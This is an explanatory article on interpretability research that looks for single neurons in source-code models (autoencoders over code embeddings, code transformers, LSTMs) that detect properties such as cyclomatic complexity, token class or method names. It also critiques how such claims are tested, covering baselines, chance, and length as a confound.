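# Finding individual neurons that detect program properties in networks trained on source code

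## Neurons, program properties and what it means to find one in the other

Programmers use neural networks trained on source code to complete half-written lines, search repositories and look for bugs. Such a network contains numbers adjusted during training, rather than written rules for what a loop or a bug is, and it uses them to compute further numbers each time it processes a piece of code. Since the early 2020s, some researchers have searched among these computed numbers for single units, or neurons, that track a property of the program, such as whether it branches a lot, sorts something or contains a security hole. When they find one, they usually say that the neuron "detects" the property. How informative that claim is depends on what they counted as a neuron, how they labelled the code with the property, and how they linked the neuron to the property.

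### Neurons and activations

A neuron is one numerical unit of a network. In the simplest case, it takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. *Mining Program Properties From Neural Networks Trained on Source Code Embeddings* (Saletta and Ferretti, 2021) uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes $\max(0, x)$, leaving positive numbers unchanged and turning negative ones into zero.

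Suppose a neuron has weights 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3 and a bias of 0.1. For the inputs 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0, the sum is 1.8 + 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.8, so the neuron outputs 1.8. For the inputs 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, the sum is 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.3. Because this sum is negative, the neuron outputs 0. The output is called the neuron's activation for that input. To find out what the neuron responds to, a researcher starts with a list of its activations, for example one for each of ten thousand programs.

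The word "neuron" refers to several different things in this literature. For Saletta and Ferretti, it means a hidden unit of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The autoencoder in their *Exploring Neural Dynamics in Source Code Processing Domain* (2023) takes 300 numbers, reduces them through layers of 200 and 100 units to a middle layer of 30, then expands them through 100 and 200 back to 300. It is trained only to match its output closely to its input, without labels for complexity or anything else.

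Other studies use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into small pieces called tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each token, which every layer updates. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, call a single dimension of any component's output a neuron. By that definition, each layer of BERT base, an early transformer for English, has 768 neurons in its output, and each attention head, which moves information between tokens, has 64. Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*, work with coordinates of the layer outputs. Each of their seven models has 9,984 such coordinates, 768 for each of 13 layers, counting the initial embedding layer.

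A transformer also has units inside its feed-forward blocks. Every layer has such a block, which processes each token's list separately. The block widens the list into a larger set of units, applies a function similar to ReLU, and narrows the result again. Sajjad and colleagues describe work that looked for factual knowledge in these units in English-language models.

Two papers that report on "neurons in a transformer" can be about different parts of it. A ReLU unit's activation is never negative, while a coordinate of a layer's output can be positive or negative. The autoencoder takes a whole method as one vector, so each neuron has one activation per method, whereas a transformer neuron has one per token. To get one activation per neuron for a whole snippet, Sharma and colleagues read the activations at a special marker at the start of the input for BERT-like models and at the last token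 for GPT-2-like ones.

### From code to numbers

A transformer receives code as a stream of tokens. The line `return n;` becomes `return`, `n` and `;`, and each token gets its own vector, which is a list of numbers. A model can also start from the abstract syntax tree, a diagram of the code's grammar in which an `if` statement is a node with its condition and body below it. Either the tokens or the tree can be used to build a code embedding, a vector that represents a piece of source code.

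Saletta and Ferretti compared three embeddings. The code2vec embedding, designed to predict a method's name, combines paths through the syntax tree into 384 numbers. They also applied doc2vec, a technique for ordinary prose, to the method's text after formatting it uniformly. The third embedding, ast2vec, applies a word-embedding technique to "words" and "sentences" derived from the syntax tree. Both doc2vec and ast2vec produce 300 numbers.

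The choice of embedding matters because the autoencoder receives only the vector, not the Java text, so it cannot recover information the embedding has discarded. The embedding can also supply the property that a neuron appears to detect. Code2vec was trained to predict method names, so if a neuron tracks names in an autoencoder fed code2vec vectors, the reason may be code2vec's training rather than anything the autoencoder learned.

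### The properties

A program property, in this work, is a fact about a piece of code that can serve as a label. The most precisely defined one is cyclomatic complexity, a count of branching that McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, proposed as a guide to which modules would be hard to test. Here is a short Java method that counts the positive numbers in an array:

```java
int countPositive(int[] a) {
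    int n = 0;              // block 1
    for (int x : a) {       // block 2: is there another element?
        if (x > 0) {        // block 3
            n++;            // block 4
        }
    }
    return n;               // block 5
}
```

Its control flow graph has one node for each block that runs straight through, and one edge for each way that execution can pass from block to block. Execution goes from 1 to 2. From 2 it goes to 3 if an element remains and to 5 if none does. From 3 it goes to 4 if the number is positive and straight back to 2 if not, and from 4 it returns to 2. That makes $n = 5$ nodes and $e = 6$ edges. The graph is in one piece, so the number of connected components is $p = 1$. The complexity is

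$$e - n + 2p = 6 - 5 + 2 = 3.$$

Both neuron papers by Saletta and Ferretti print a different formula, $e - n + p$, which gives 2 for this graph. In graph theory, this formula counts the independent circuits of a graph in which every node can be reached from every other. A program's graph doesn't meet that condition because nothing leads out of the exit, so McCabe imagines an extra edge from the exit back to the entry. With that edge the example has 7 edges, and 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 again. The two papers don't mention the extra edge. This omission probably didn't affect their labels, because they describe calculating the number by counting constructs in the source, with one point for the start of the method and one for each conditional, loop and so on. The method above gets one point for its start, one for the `for` and one for the `if`, which also makes 3.

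For structured programs, McCabe's number equals the number of decisions plus one, so adding statements that make no decisions doesn't change it. A program of 25 consecutive `if` statements has a complexity of 26, although it has about 33.5 million possible paths. To get a yes-or-no label, Saletta and Ferretti call a method complex if its number is at least 10, which McCabe had used as an upper limit for modules and described as "reasonable, but not magical". Methods with many branches also tend to be long, so a neuron that separates complex from simple methods may be responding to length. The label alone isn't enough to tell which property the neuron responds to.

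The same authors also label methods by name, assuming that a method's name summarises what it does. A method is positive for "sort" if its name contains that string. These labels are easy to produce but rather rough. For example, they treat "hash" as a term from cryptography, but the string also occurs in `hashCode`, a routine method that Java classes commonly define and that does no encryption. In 2023 Saletta and Ferretti added a label for input/output type, which records whether a method takes an array and whether it returns one. Taking and returning an array suggests sorting or filtering, while taking an array and returning a single element suggests a search.

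Sharma and colleagues use other kinds of labels. Token class identifies a single token as an identifier, keyword, string, modifier, type or number. The defect label records whether a piece of code is faulty. Faults that an attacker can exploit are called vulnerabilities. The clone label records whether one of two code fragments duplicates the other, in text or in behaviour. For defects and clones, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the task, training it further on labelled examples, before recording activations. Finding defect information in those neurons is therefore less surprising than finding complexity in an autoencoder trained without labels.

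### Three strengths of claim

Suppose a researcher reports that a neuron detects high complexity. In its weakest sense, this means that the neuron's activation, averaged over many methods, is higher for complex methods than for simple ones. Such a neuron can still be useless for judging any particular method. If complex methods average 0.6 and simple ones 0.5, with both groups spread widely between 0 and 2, the difference in averages may be real, but an activation of 0.7 is almost no help in telling whether the method that produced it is complex.

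A stronger claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that an observer can read it from the activations. The rule for doing so may be a cut-off on one neuron, or a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the activations of many neurons. The rule must work on code that was not used to choose it. Decodability concerns what information is present in the activations. A network that learns to reproduce vectors built from syntax trees has to preserve much of what those vectors contain, and some of that will correlate with branching whether or not the network uses anything like "complexity" in its computation.

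The strongest claim is that the network causally uses the property, meaning that altering the property's representation changes the output as predicted. The usual test is ablation, in which the researcher fixes a neuron's activation at zero or at its average and observes the output. The change has to match the prediction because enough damage to any network will change its output. If a bug detector relies on a certain neuron to recognise vulnerable code, switching that neuron off should make the detector miss vulnerabilities but leave its other answers mostly unchanged. The prediction is harder to specify for an autoencoder, because its output is a reconstructed vector and not a judgement about the program.

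Sajjad and colleagues divide the available methods in much the same way. Training probes and matching activations to labels can both find neurons that carry a concept, but neither shows that those neurons affect the model's predictions. Showing that requires ablation or a method that traces a prediction back to the neurons that contributed to it.

The code studies took their approach from earlier work on images and text, which reached different points on this scale. For *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained an autoencoder without labels on frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then tested each neuron as a face detector at 20 evenly spaced cut-offs. The best neuron classified 81.7% of 37,000 test images correctly, against 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. When they retrained the network without the images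 in which a standard face detector had found a face, the best neuron dropped to 72.5%. So exposure to faces mattered, but the best of many neurons can beat blind guessing by several points even with hardly any faces to learn from. These results are evidence that faces were decodable. Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, obtained a causal result with a language model trained on Amazon reviews. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, a classifier that favoured few inputs led them to a single unit, out of 4,096, that was highly predictive of whether a review was positive or negative, and overwriting that unit's value steered the sentiment of the generated text. A later replication, *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, also found a strongly predictive neuron, but with the opposite polarity, so the sign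 of the activation varies arbitrarily between training runs.

### Neurons that respond to several things

Radford and colleagues consider it an open question why sentiment is concentrated in one unit. They suggest that their network's arithmetic may encourage this because it operates on each unit separately. By the same argument, there is some reason to expect meaningful single neurons among ReLU units and feed-forward units, but less reason to expect them among the coordinates of a transformer layer's output, where no function is applied to each coordinate separately.

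Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. Sharma and colleagues show one in the first layer of CodeBERT, a transformer trained on code and English. Its activation is positive for numbers and negative for identifiers. The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a pattern across several neurons.

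For example, two neurons could represent three properties if code that handles strings produces the activations (1, 0), code that opens files produces (0, 1), code that does arithmetic produces (1, 1), and code that does none of these produces (0, 0). The first neuron is equally active for strings and arithmetic, and the second for files and arithmetic, so neither identifies a single property on its own. Combining their activations does: the first minus the second is 1 only for strings, the second minus the first is 1 only for files, and the sum is 2 only for arithmetic. However, code that both handles strings and opens files produces (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), the same pattern as arithmetic, so the scheme works well only if the properties seldom occur together.

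Testing single neurons in such a network can produce both false positives and false negatives. If the test set contained only string-handling and file-handling code, the first neuron would look like a perfect string detector, because the set would include none of the arithmetic code that also activates it. A search for a neuron dedicated to arithmetic would fail, even though the network represents arithmetic. Ablation results would also be ambiguous. Setting the first neuron to zero would remove the string signal and make arithmetic look like file access, so a change in the output would not show whether the network had been using the string signal or the arithmetic signal.

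## Inspecting the code that activates a neuron

The most direct way to find out what a neuron responds to is to read the code that activates it most. A researcher runs the network on a large collection of code, records the neuron's activation for each token, line or method, and reads the ten or twenty items with the highest activations. If nearly all of them are sorting routines, the researcher names the neuron after sorting. Saletta and Ferretti, for instance, list the top methods for autoencoder neurons that they selected by how varied their activations are. Researchers can also leave the code in its original order and colour each character or token by the neuron's activation, which also shows where the neuron is inactive.

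Neither version needs labels, so a reader can discover a property that nobody had thought to label. The weakness is that the name the reader gives a neuron is one person's summary of a few examples.

### Cells that track quotes and indentation

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, coloured text in this way for networks that predict the next character. They trained some on the source of the Linux kernel, about 6.2 million characters of C, and others on *War and Peace*. The networks were recurrent, meaning that they read one character at a time and carry numbers forward from each step to the next. The ones they inspected were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), in which a neuron is a memory cell. A cell stores one number $c$ and updates it at each character:

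$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is a proposed new value between −1 and 1, and $f_t$ and $i_t$ are "gates" between 0 and 1. The gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old value the cell keeps, and $i_t$ sets how much of the new value it adds. The network recomputes all three at every step. For example, a cell could track whether the current character is inside a string. At the opening quotation mark, $f_t = 0$, $i_t = 1$ and $g_t = 1$, which sets the cell to 1. For every character inside the string, $f_t = 1$ and $i_t = 0$, so the cell stays at 1. At the closing quotation mark, both gates are 0, so the cell returns to 0.

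Karpathy and colleagues point out that a cell that tracks a property of text is easy to write by hand. They looked for such cells in networks trained on real text and found several. Some turned on inside quotes, inside strings or comments, or in the parenthesis after an `if`. Another grew stronger as the indentation of a block increased. One tracked line length, starting high and falling with each character until the next line break. This last cell seems to come from the network trained on *War and Peace*, where a line break comes about every 70 characters.

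The quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though the error signal during training reached back at most 100 characters and so could not directly reward the network for remembering anything longer. This makes the cell more convincing than a coloured passage usually is. The paper suggests that the cell developed on short quotations and then generalised to long ones.

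They also tested how well the LSTM predicted closing braces in the kernel code, comparing it with a model that predicts each character from the previous 20. When the matching opening brace was at most 20 characters back, the LSTM did only slightly better. Beyond that, its lead grew up to a distance of about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. So the network carries information about open blocks over long stretches of code. This doesn't establish which cells carry it, because they didn't alter any cell to see whether the predictions got worse.

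The paper gives no figure for how many cells are interpretable. In a blog post from the same year, Karpathy informally estimated the share at about 5%, without specifying the network. That would be about 26 cells in a layer of 512. He called conclusions of this kind "slightly hand-wavy" because the network spreads its information over many cells. The cells in the paper are therefore probably good examples from a small minority.

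### Token neurons in code transformers

Sharma and colleagues inspected transformers in the same way, treating each coordinate of a layer's output as a neuron. They read the words that most activated a neuron only if a trained probe had ranked that neuron as important for a class of token. Their examples from five models are below.

| Model | Layer | Neuron | Top five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT-Python | 5 | 519 | 79, 104, 78, 118, 99 |
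| CodeGPT-Java | 5 | 305 | identity, break, interval, unit, class |
| GraphCodeBERT | 5 | 246 | boolean, CUSTOM, static, "default", "gzip" |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 654 | protected, private, 64, 'o', '0' |
| UniXCoder | 0 | 625 | END, byte, R, range, U |

Only neuron 519's list contains words from a single class. The authors call it a "number neuron" and the clearest case they found of a neuron with a single meaning. Neuron 305's list mixes keywords with identifiers, which they interpret as either superposition or one broader property, "text". Neuron 246's five words are a type, an identifier, a modifier and two strings, covering four of the six classes in their data. The probe had already selected these neurons, so a random sample would probably have more mixed lists.

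They also coloured lines of code for two neurons in CodeBERT. Neuron 717 of layer 7 responds mainly to strings but also to a parenthesis, and they leave open whether this is a second meaning or noise. Deciding would require counting how often parentheses activate the neuron across the whole dataset, not just in a few coloured lines.

The other is neuron 47 of layer 0, which is positive for numbers and negative for identifiers. A researcher who sorted the tokens by activation and read only the top of the list would see the numbers and miss the identifiers, so both ends of the list need to be read when a neuron's activation can be negative. Layer 0 is the embedding layer, before any information has passed between tokens, so this neuron's activation depends only on the token itself and its position. It can separate `79` from `count`, but it can't track whether a token is inside a comment that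 began three lines earlier, as some of the LSTM cells appear to do.

### What the top examples leave out

Top examples come from one extreme of a neuron's range, and this can mislead a reader about what the neuron detects. The line-length counter's value is highest at the start of a line, so its top examples would all be first characters, and the obvious name would be "start of line". The top examples for the indentation cell would all be deeply nested code, with no sign that the cell also distinguishes one level of indentation from two. Colouring running text avoids this mistake, but nobody can read enough coloured text to check thousands of neurons.

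A short list also fits many descriptions. The five words for neuron 519 are all whole numbers between 78 and 118, and in ASCII, the standard numbering of characters, each stands for a letter (O, h, N, v and c). The neuron may respond to numbers in general, to numbers of about a hundred, or to character codes such as those in a table of bytes. To choose between these descriptions, a researcher would have to look at its activations for numbers outside the list, such as 3, 2048 and 0.5.

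Readers can also easily see a pattern that isn't there, because code is so repetitive that unrelated snippets often share something. Each of the models that Sharma and colleagues studied has 9,984 neurons. If a reader would find a common property in one out of ten lists of randomly chosen code, they would name about 1,000 of these neurons even if all of them were meaningless. A simple control is to mix random lists in with the real ones, without telling the reader which are which, and count how many of the random ones the reader names.

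Even when a neuron's top examples have something in common, a name based on them can be wrong. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes neurons in BERT that appear to encode a single, simple concept but in fact encode something far more complex. The paper reports the same effect for directions, which are weighted sums of neuron activations, and attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. A plausible explanation is that similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences with the highest sums for almost any direction resemble one another. If so, a shared theme in a neuron's top examples is poor evidence that training gave that particular neuron a role.

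This result might not apply to every kind of neuron. It concerns coordinates of a transformer's vectors, so it applies most directly to neurons like 519 and 717, and less to LSTM cells and ReLU units, which the network operates on one at a time.

Bolukbasi and colleagues identify the data as the other source of the illusion. Common text datasets cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences, so a neuron's top examples depend on which strongly activating sentences a dataset happens to contain. The same neuron could therefore seem to mean different things in different datasets, and a reader with only one dataset would have no reason to doubt the label they first gave it.

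Collections of code are narrow in the same way. Kernel code in C has no classes, and a set of Java web applications contains little code that manages memory by hand. A single file with a long table of character codes could fill the top of a "number" list with values like 79 and 104. Sharma and colleagues give top words from one token-tagging dataset, built around Java's token classes, even for the CodeGPT model trained on Python. Repeating the inspection on Python files, and on Java from other projects, would be an easy way to check whether the name "number neuron" fits.

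### Scoring a description by its predictions

A stricter approach is to treat the description as a prediction. If a neuron responds to numbers, its activation should be high on numbers the person who named it has never seen, and low on everything else.

Perhaps the most common evaluation, according to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), is weaker than that. People look at highly activating inputs and judge whether the description fits each one, and the score is the fraction that fit. Broad descriptions do well on this test. "Number" fits all five top words of neuron 519, but so does "token". In 2017, Bau and colleagues instead divided the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and fit the description by the number that do at least one of the two. Suppose a neuron is active on 5 tokens, all of them numbers, in a file containing 100 numbers. The description "number" scores 5/5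 on the first test but 5/100 on the second, because the neuron was inactive on the other 95 numbers.

For language models, many researchers now use an automatic procedure that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) applies it to every neuron of one model, in these steps:

1. A separate language model writes a description of what activates the neuron.
2. A language model uses the description to predict the neuron's activations on new text.
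3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations, where 1 means that they rise and fall in exact proportion.

Suppose a neuron's activations on the five tokens of `total = 79 + 3` are 0.1, 0, 0.9, 0 and 0. The description "numbers" predicts 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, which has a correlation of 0.58 with the actual activations. "Numbers of about a hundred" predicts 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.99. The procedure can therefore distinguish two descriptions that a list of top words can't, as long as the new text includes both small and large numbers.

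Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended the scoring and examined its reliability. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) computes the correlation for neurons in image models over a full test set of 10,000 inputs, using another model to judge whether each image contains the concept. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) uses a model to rate each token of a passage against the description, on scales such as one from "not the described thing" to "the strongest possible instance". It examines structural shortcuts in the data behind such scores. For example, if every test passage had its peak activation near the middle, a model could score well by always predicting a peak there, whatever the description.

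Little of this work concerns code. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to explain polysemantic neurons, and some of its descriptions are of code patterns. They include "the closing curly brace" and several variations on the `#` sign: the symbol itself, a `#` in a comment within a block of code, and the position just before a comment. These descriptions lead to different predictions, since a `#` can also occur inside a string or at the start of an `#include` line in C. But the neurons come from general-purpose language models. For models built for code, *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) compares activations across programming languages to find neurons that respond selectively to one of them. Scored descriptions of neurons in such models seem to be rare, if anyone has published them at all.

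That is a little surprising, because code is easier to score than prose or images. A parser can determine whether each character of a C file is inside a string, whereas deciding whether a sentence is sarcastic takes judgement. Testing the quote cell on the Linux kernel would only require correlating the cell's value with the parser's output on files that nobody had looked at when naming the cell, without a second language model.

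## Testing one neuron as a classifier of programs

A parser can label code before anyone looks at the neurons, so a researcher can skip the naming step and measure how well each neuron's activation separates code that has a property from code that doesn't. Saletta and Ferretti adapted the face-detection study's threshold test to source code in 2021 and repeated it in 2023 with new test data and new labels. They tried ten cut-offs on each neuron's activation and used the best accuracy as its score.

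For cyclomatic complexity, the best neuron scored 89% on a sample where guessing gets 50%, which is too high to be explained by chance. However, the autoencoder received vectors built from the code's syntax tree, and complex methods differ from simple ones in more than their branching. The score alone therefore doesn't show that training produced a complexity detector.

### From a Java method to 330 activations

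Both papers trained their autoencoders on a collection of over 400,000 Java methods from popular GitHub projects. For the tests, the 2021 paper used methods from held-out parts of the collection, and the 2023 paper used methods from another Java dataset. The 2021 paper trained one autoencoder for each of three embeddings (code2vec, doc2vec and ast2vec), and the 2023 paper dropped code2vec.

*code2vec* (Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2018) represents a method as a vector computed from its syntax tree, whose leaves hold the names and values in the code. The network takes paths that run from one leaf up through the tree and down to another, and turns each path, together with its two end leaves, into a vector. It then takes a weighted average of these path vectors, having learned during training how much weight to give each path. Alon and colleagues trained the network on about 14 million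 methods to predict a method's name from its body. In one example, it predicts the suitable names `contains`, `get` and `indexOf` for three methods that each loop over a list and contain a single `if`.

Doc2vec learns a vector for each document, which here is the text of a method. It trains the vector to help predict the document's words, so documents with similar words get similar vectors. Saletta and Ferretti did not expect this technique, designed for prose, to suit code particularly well.

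Saletta explains how ast2vec works in her doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence for Program Comprehension*. Each "word" is a node of the syntax tree joined to its children. For `if (x > 0) n++;`, a simplified version of the word for the `if` node would be `If_Comparison_Statement`. A "sentence" is the list of words along a random walk from one leaf of the tree to another, with one walk starting at each leaf. The doc2vec algorithm then turns all the sentences into a single vector. Saletta built some versions that keep the programmer's identifiers and some that drop them. The 2023 neuron paper describes ast2vec as using both structure and identifiers.

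Saletta and Ferretti tested only the autoencoder's middle layer, which has 30 neurons, and the two hidden layers of the decoder, the half that rebuilds the input, which have 100 and 200. The total is 330 neurons for an input of 300 numbers. Layer sizes scale with the input, so code2vec's 384 numbers give about 420 neurons. Saletta and Ferretti left out the encoder because it is still compressing the input, and they expected the relevant features to remain in the later layers. The decoder computes the activations of its 300 neurons entirely from the 30 in the middle layer, so those 300 aren't separate sources of information.

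### The test on ten methods

Here are ten invented methods and the activation of one invented neuron on each. Five of the methods are "complex", meaning they have a complexity of at least 10.

| Method | Lines | Complexity | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `getName` | 3 | 1 | simple | 0 |
| `setId` | 3 | 1 | simple | 0 |
| `isEmpty` | 5 | 2 | simple | 0.1 |
| `formatLabel` | 12 | 3 | simple | 0.5 |
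| `buildMenu` | 64 | 2 | simple | 1.1 |
| `planRoute` | 29 | 10 | complex | 0.7 |
| `parseDate` | 38 | 12 | complex | 0.9 |
| `checkOrder` | 47 | 14 | complex | 1.3 |
| `mergeRecords` | 58 | 17 | complex | 1.5 |
| `readHeader` | 95 | 23 | complex | 1.8 |

The highest activation is 1.8, so ten cut-offs run from 0 to 1.8 in steps of 0.2. At each one, the rule predicts "complex" if the activation is above the cut-off and "simple" otherwise. At a cut-off of 0.6, the rule correctly labels all five complex methods and four of the five simple ones. Its only error is `buildMenu`, a long method with almost no branching.

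| Cut-off | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 10 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The neuron's score is the best of these results, 90%. The procedure scores every other neuron the same way and reports the highest score. In Saletta and Ferretti's text, the cut-offs lie between the neuron's lowest and highest activations, but in their printed algorithm they start at zero. The two ranges are the same for any ReLU neuron that outputs zero for at least one method.

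The procedure spaces its cut-offs evenly by value, which can make a neuron look worse than it is. If a neuron outputs 40 for one method and less than 4 for all the others, the second cut-off is 4.4, so only the cut-off at zero can separate the others from one another.

Second, the rule always treats a high activation as a "yes". Suppose another neuron outputs 1.8 minus each activation in the table. It carries the same information, but its best result is 50%, which it gets when the cut-off classifies every method as simple. Running the test again with the labels swapped would find such neurons.

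### Labels and scores

The paper's complexity count adds one for each conditional, loop, Boolean condition, and `case` or `default` block. A `default` block adds no decision, so the total can be slightly higher than McCabe's number. For the name labels, a string counts anywhere in the name, which produces some odd positives: `allocateBuffer` counts for "locate", and `getLatest` counts for "test".

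The 2021 paper reports these scores for the best neuron in each autoencoder, along with a few further combinations of name strings.

| Label | code2vec | doc2vec | ast2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Complexity of at least 10 | 62% | 82% | 89% |
| "sort" | 63% | 74% | 77% |
| "find" | 63% | 87% | 70% |
| "search" | 70% | 64% | 87% |
| "locate" | 60% | 59% | 63% |
| "hash" | 91% | 71% | 60% |
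| "crypt" | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| "hash" or "crypt" | 79% | 68% | 59% |
| "hash" or "sort" | 69% | 69% | 60% |

The 2023 paper adds two name labels and two labels based on a method's input and output. The input/output labels cover only methods that take at least one argument and return something.

| Label | doc2vec | ast2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 52% |
| Complexity of at least 10 | 81% | 84% |
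| "test" | 63% | 71% |
| "daemon" | 70% | 68% |
| Takes an array and returns one | 64% | 65% |
| Returns an array | 59% | 64% |

These are the best neurons. Most neurons in the 2023 paper score between 50% and 55% on every label, and only a few do much better.

Every sample has as many positives as negatives, but highly complex methods are probably rare in real projects. Suppose 20 of a project's 1,000 methods are complex, and a neuron classifies 89% of both groups correctly. It would flag about 18 of the complex methods and about 108 of the simple ones, so only one flag in seven would be right. This matters for the uses that Saletta and Ferretti suggest, such as tagging code in repositories or highlighting bad practices in an editor.

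The embedding strongly affects the scores, though not always as the authors expected. They chose code2vec partly because its training on method names should help with the name labels, but it scores highest only when "hash" is involved. Doc2vec, which they expected to be a poor fit, reaches 87% on "find".

One possible reason is that doc2vec had access to the method's name. Code2vec has to work without it, and in the examples from Alon and colleagues the method is called `f`. Neither neuron paper mentions removing the name before computing the doc2vec and ast2vec vectors. If it was still in the text, the input for a method called `find` contained the label. This would help less with a name like `findByUuid`, which is a different word from `find` unless the software splits it up.

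A network can hold information about a property even when every neuron scores low on it. A method's first line shows whether it returns an array, yet no single neuron gets beyond 64%. In *Towards Demystifying Dimensions of Source Code Embeddings*, Rabin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on all 384 code2vec coordinates at once to recognise the ten most frequent method names in a large Java collection. On balanced test sets, these classifiers were right 93.7% of the time on average. Most of the names were different from those in the neuron papers, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Rabin and colleagues also found that useful information was spread more evenly over the code2vec coordinates than over features they had designed by hand, and testing one neuron at a time is badly suited to detecting information spread in this way.

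### How far chance can raise the best score

The reported accuracy is the best of 330 × 10 = 3,300 attempts, so some of it could be luck. Suppose the labels are random and the sample has 600 methods, the minimum in the 2023 paper. One neuron with one cut-off will then be right 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{600}} \approx 0.02,$$

or two percentage points. The best of 3,300 independent attempts would typically be about 3.6 standard deviations above the average, which is 57%.

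The real attempts are far from independent, because neighbouring cut-offs classify most methods the same way, some neurons are zero for nearly every method, and all the decoder neurons depend on the same 30 middle ones. Thirty independent attempts would typically reach about 54%, close to the 52 to 54% that Saletta and Ferretti measured when they ran the same search on random labels.

The random-label baseline is therefore a good answer to the worry about many attempts, at least for the high scores, because luck doesn't explain the difference between 54% and 89%. Even the 59% for methods that return an array is hard to explain by chance with 600 methods, although a neuron with that score is of little use as a classifier.

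The baseline is less convincing for the weaker name labels from 2021. That paper doesn't give the sample sizes, and few methods have "locate" or "crypt" in their names. With only 50 methods in each class, the standard deviation rises to five points, and the best of thirty independent attempts would typically reach 60%. These two labels score between 59% and 63%. One could settle this by shuffling the labels within each label's own sample, repeating the full search many times, and counting how often the best random score matches the real one.

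A smaller problem is that the algorithm chooses the neuron and the cut-off on the same sample used to compute the score, so the score is slightly too high. With 600 methods, the measured accuracy of a neuron whose true accuracy is 89% would vary by about 1.3 points from sample to sample, so the excess is probably only a point or two. Le and colleagues did the same when testing neurons on faces, but they had 37,000 test images, so the effect was negligible. Choosing the neuron and cut-off on half of the methods and scoring on the other half would remove the bias.

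The 2023 results are a partial check, because they come from newly trained autoencoders and a different test sample of methods. The second experiment repeated the search for the best neuron instead of retesting the one found in the first. The complexity score for doc2vec hardly changed, from 82% to 81%, but the score for ast2vec fell from 89% to 84%. That fall is rather large for sampling error alone if both samples had about 600 methods. It could come from the new data or the new training run.

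### What the autoencoder adds to its input

Random labels are unrelated to the methods, so beating them shows only that a neuron responds to something correlated with complexity. It doesn't show that the autoencoder learned this response, because a single number in the input might already contain the same information.

Le and colleagues ran baselines that the code papers lack. Before training, the best neuron in their network detected faces with 67.0% accuracy. They also took 100,000 random patches from the training images, measured how similar each patch was to every test image, and applied the threshold test to these similarities. The best patch reached 74.0%. Guessing gives 64.8% and the trained neuron reached 81.7%, so simple comparison with an image patch achieved more than half of the trained neuron's gain over guessing.

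The equivalent for code would be to run the threshold test on each of the autoencoder's 300 input numbers. If the best input scored 65% on complexity, the neuron's 89% would show that the autoencoder had learned to combine information scattered across its inputs. If the best input scored 88%, the neuron would mostly be passing on information that ast2vec had already supplied in a single number.

The second outcome is quite possible. The complexity label counts constructs such as `if` and `for`, and ast2vec makes its words out of the same constructs. Saletta and Ferretti attribute the label's high score to the structural information in the embedding. They note that their results reflect both the embedding and the autoencoder, but they don't measure the two separately.

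An autoencoder with random weights would be another useful comparison. Its neurons are untrained, but each computes an arbitrary mixture of the inputs, so they could still score well if complexity affected many of the input numbers at once.

To embed a new document, doc2vec typically starts from small random numbers and adjusts them for each word, so longer documents probably end up with larger vectors. The same would apply to ast2vec, because longer methods have more leaves and therefore more sentences. Code2vec takes a weighted average, which doesn't grow in the same way with the number of paths. As expected under this explanation, complexity is hard to read from a single code2vec neuron (62%) and much easier to read from a single neuron in the other two embeddings (82% and 89%).

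This is only a conjecture. Neither paper tests it, though comparing the average size of the vectors for complex and simple methods would be a quick check. The 2023 paper does report that 39 of the 330 ast2vec neurons scored above 80% on complexity, which seems to reflect a broad property of the input more than a single specialised neuron. Only one doc2vec neuron passed 80%, but since the best doc2vec score was 81%, others may have come close.

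### Length as a rival explanation

In the invented example, a rule that calls a method complex if it has more than 20 lines gives the same answer as the neuron for all ten methods, including the wrong answer for `buildMenu`. Nobody could tell from these data whether the neuron detects branching or length.

The real data may have the same problem. A method needs at least nine decisions to reach a complexity of 10, and nine decisions usually take a fair amount of code. The simple class contains every method below 10, including the many Java methods that only read or set one value in a few lines. A balanced sample therefore probably compares mostly long methods with mostly short ones. Rabin and colleagues even list the number of lines as a complexity feature, along with loops, conditions and decisions.

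Neither neuron paper reports how well length alone predicts the complexity label. This would be easy to measure by applying the same ten cut-offs to line counts. If length scored 90%, a neuron's score of 89% would be no evidence that it detects anything more specific than length.

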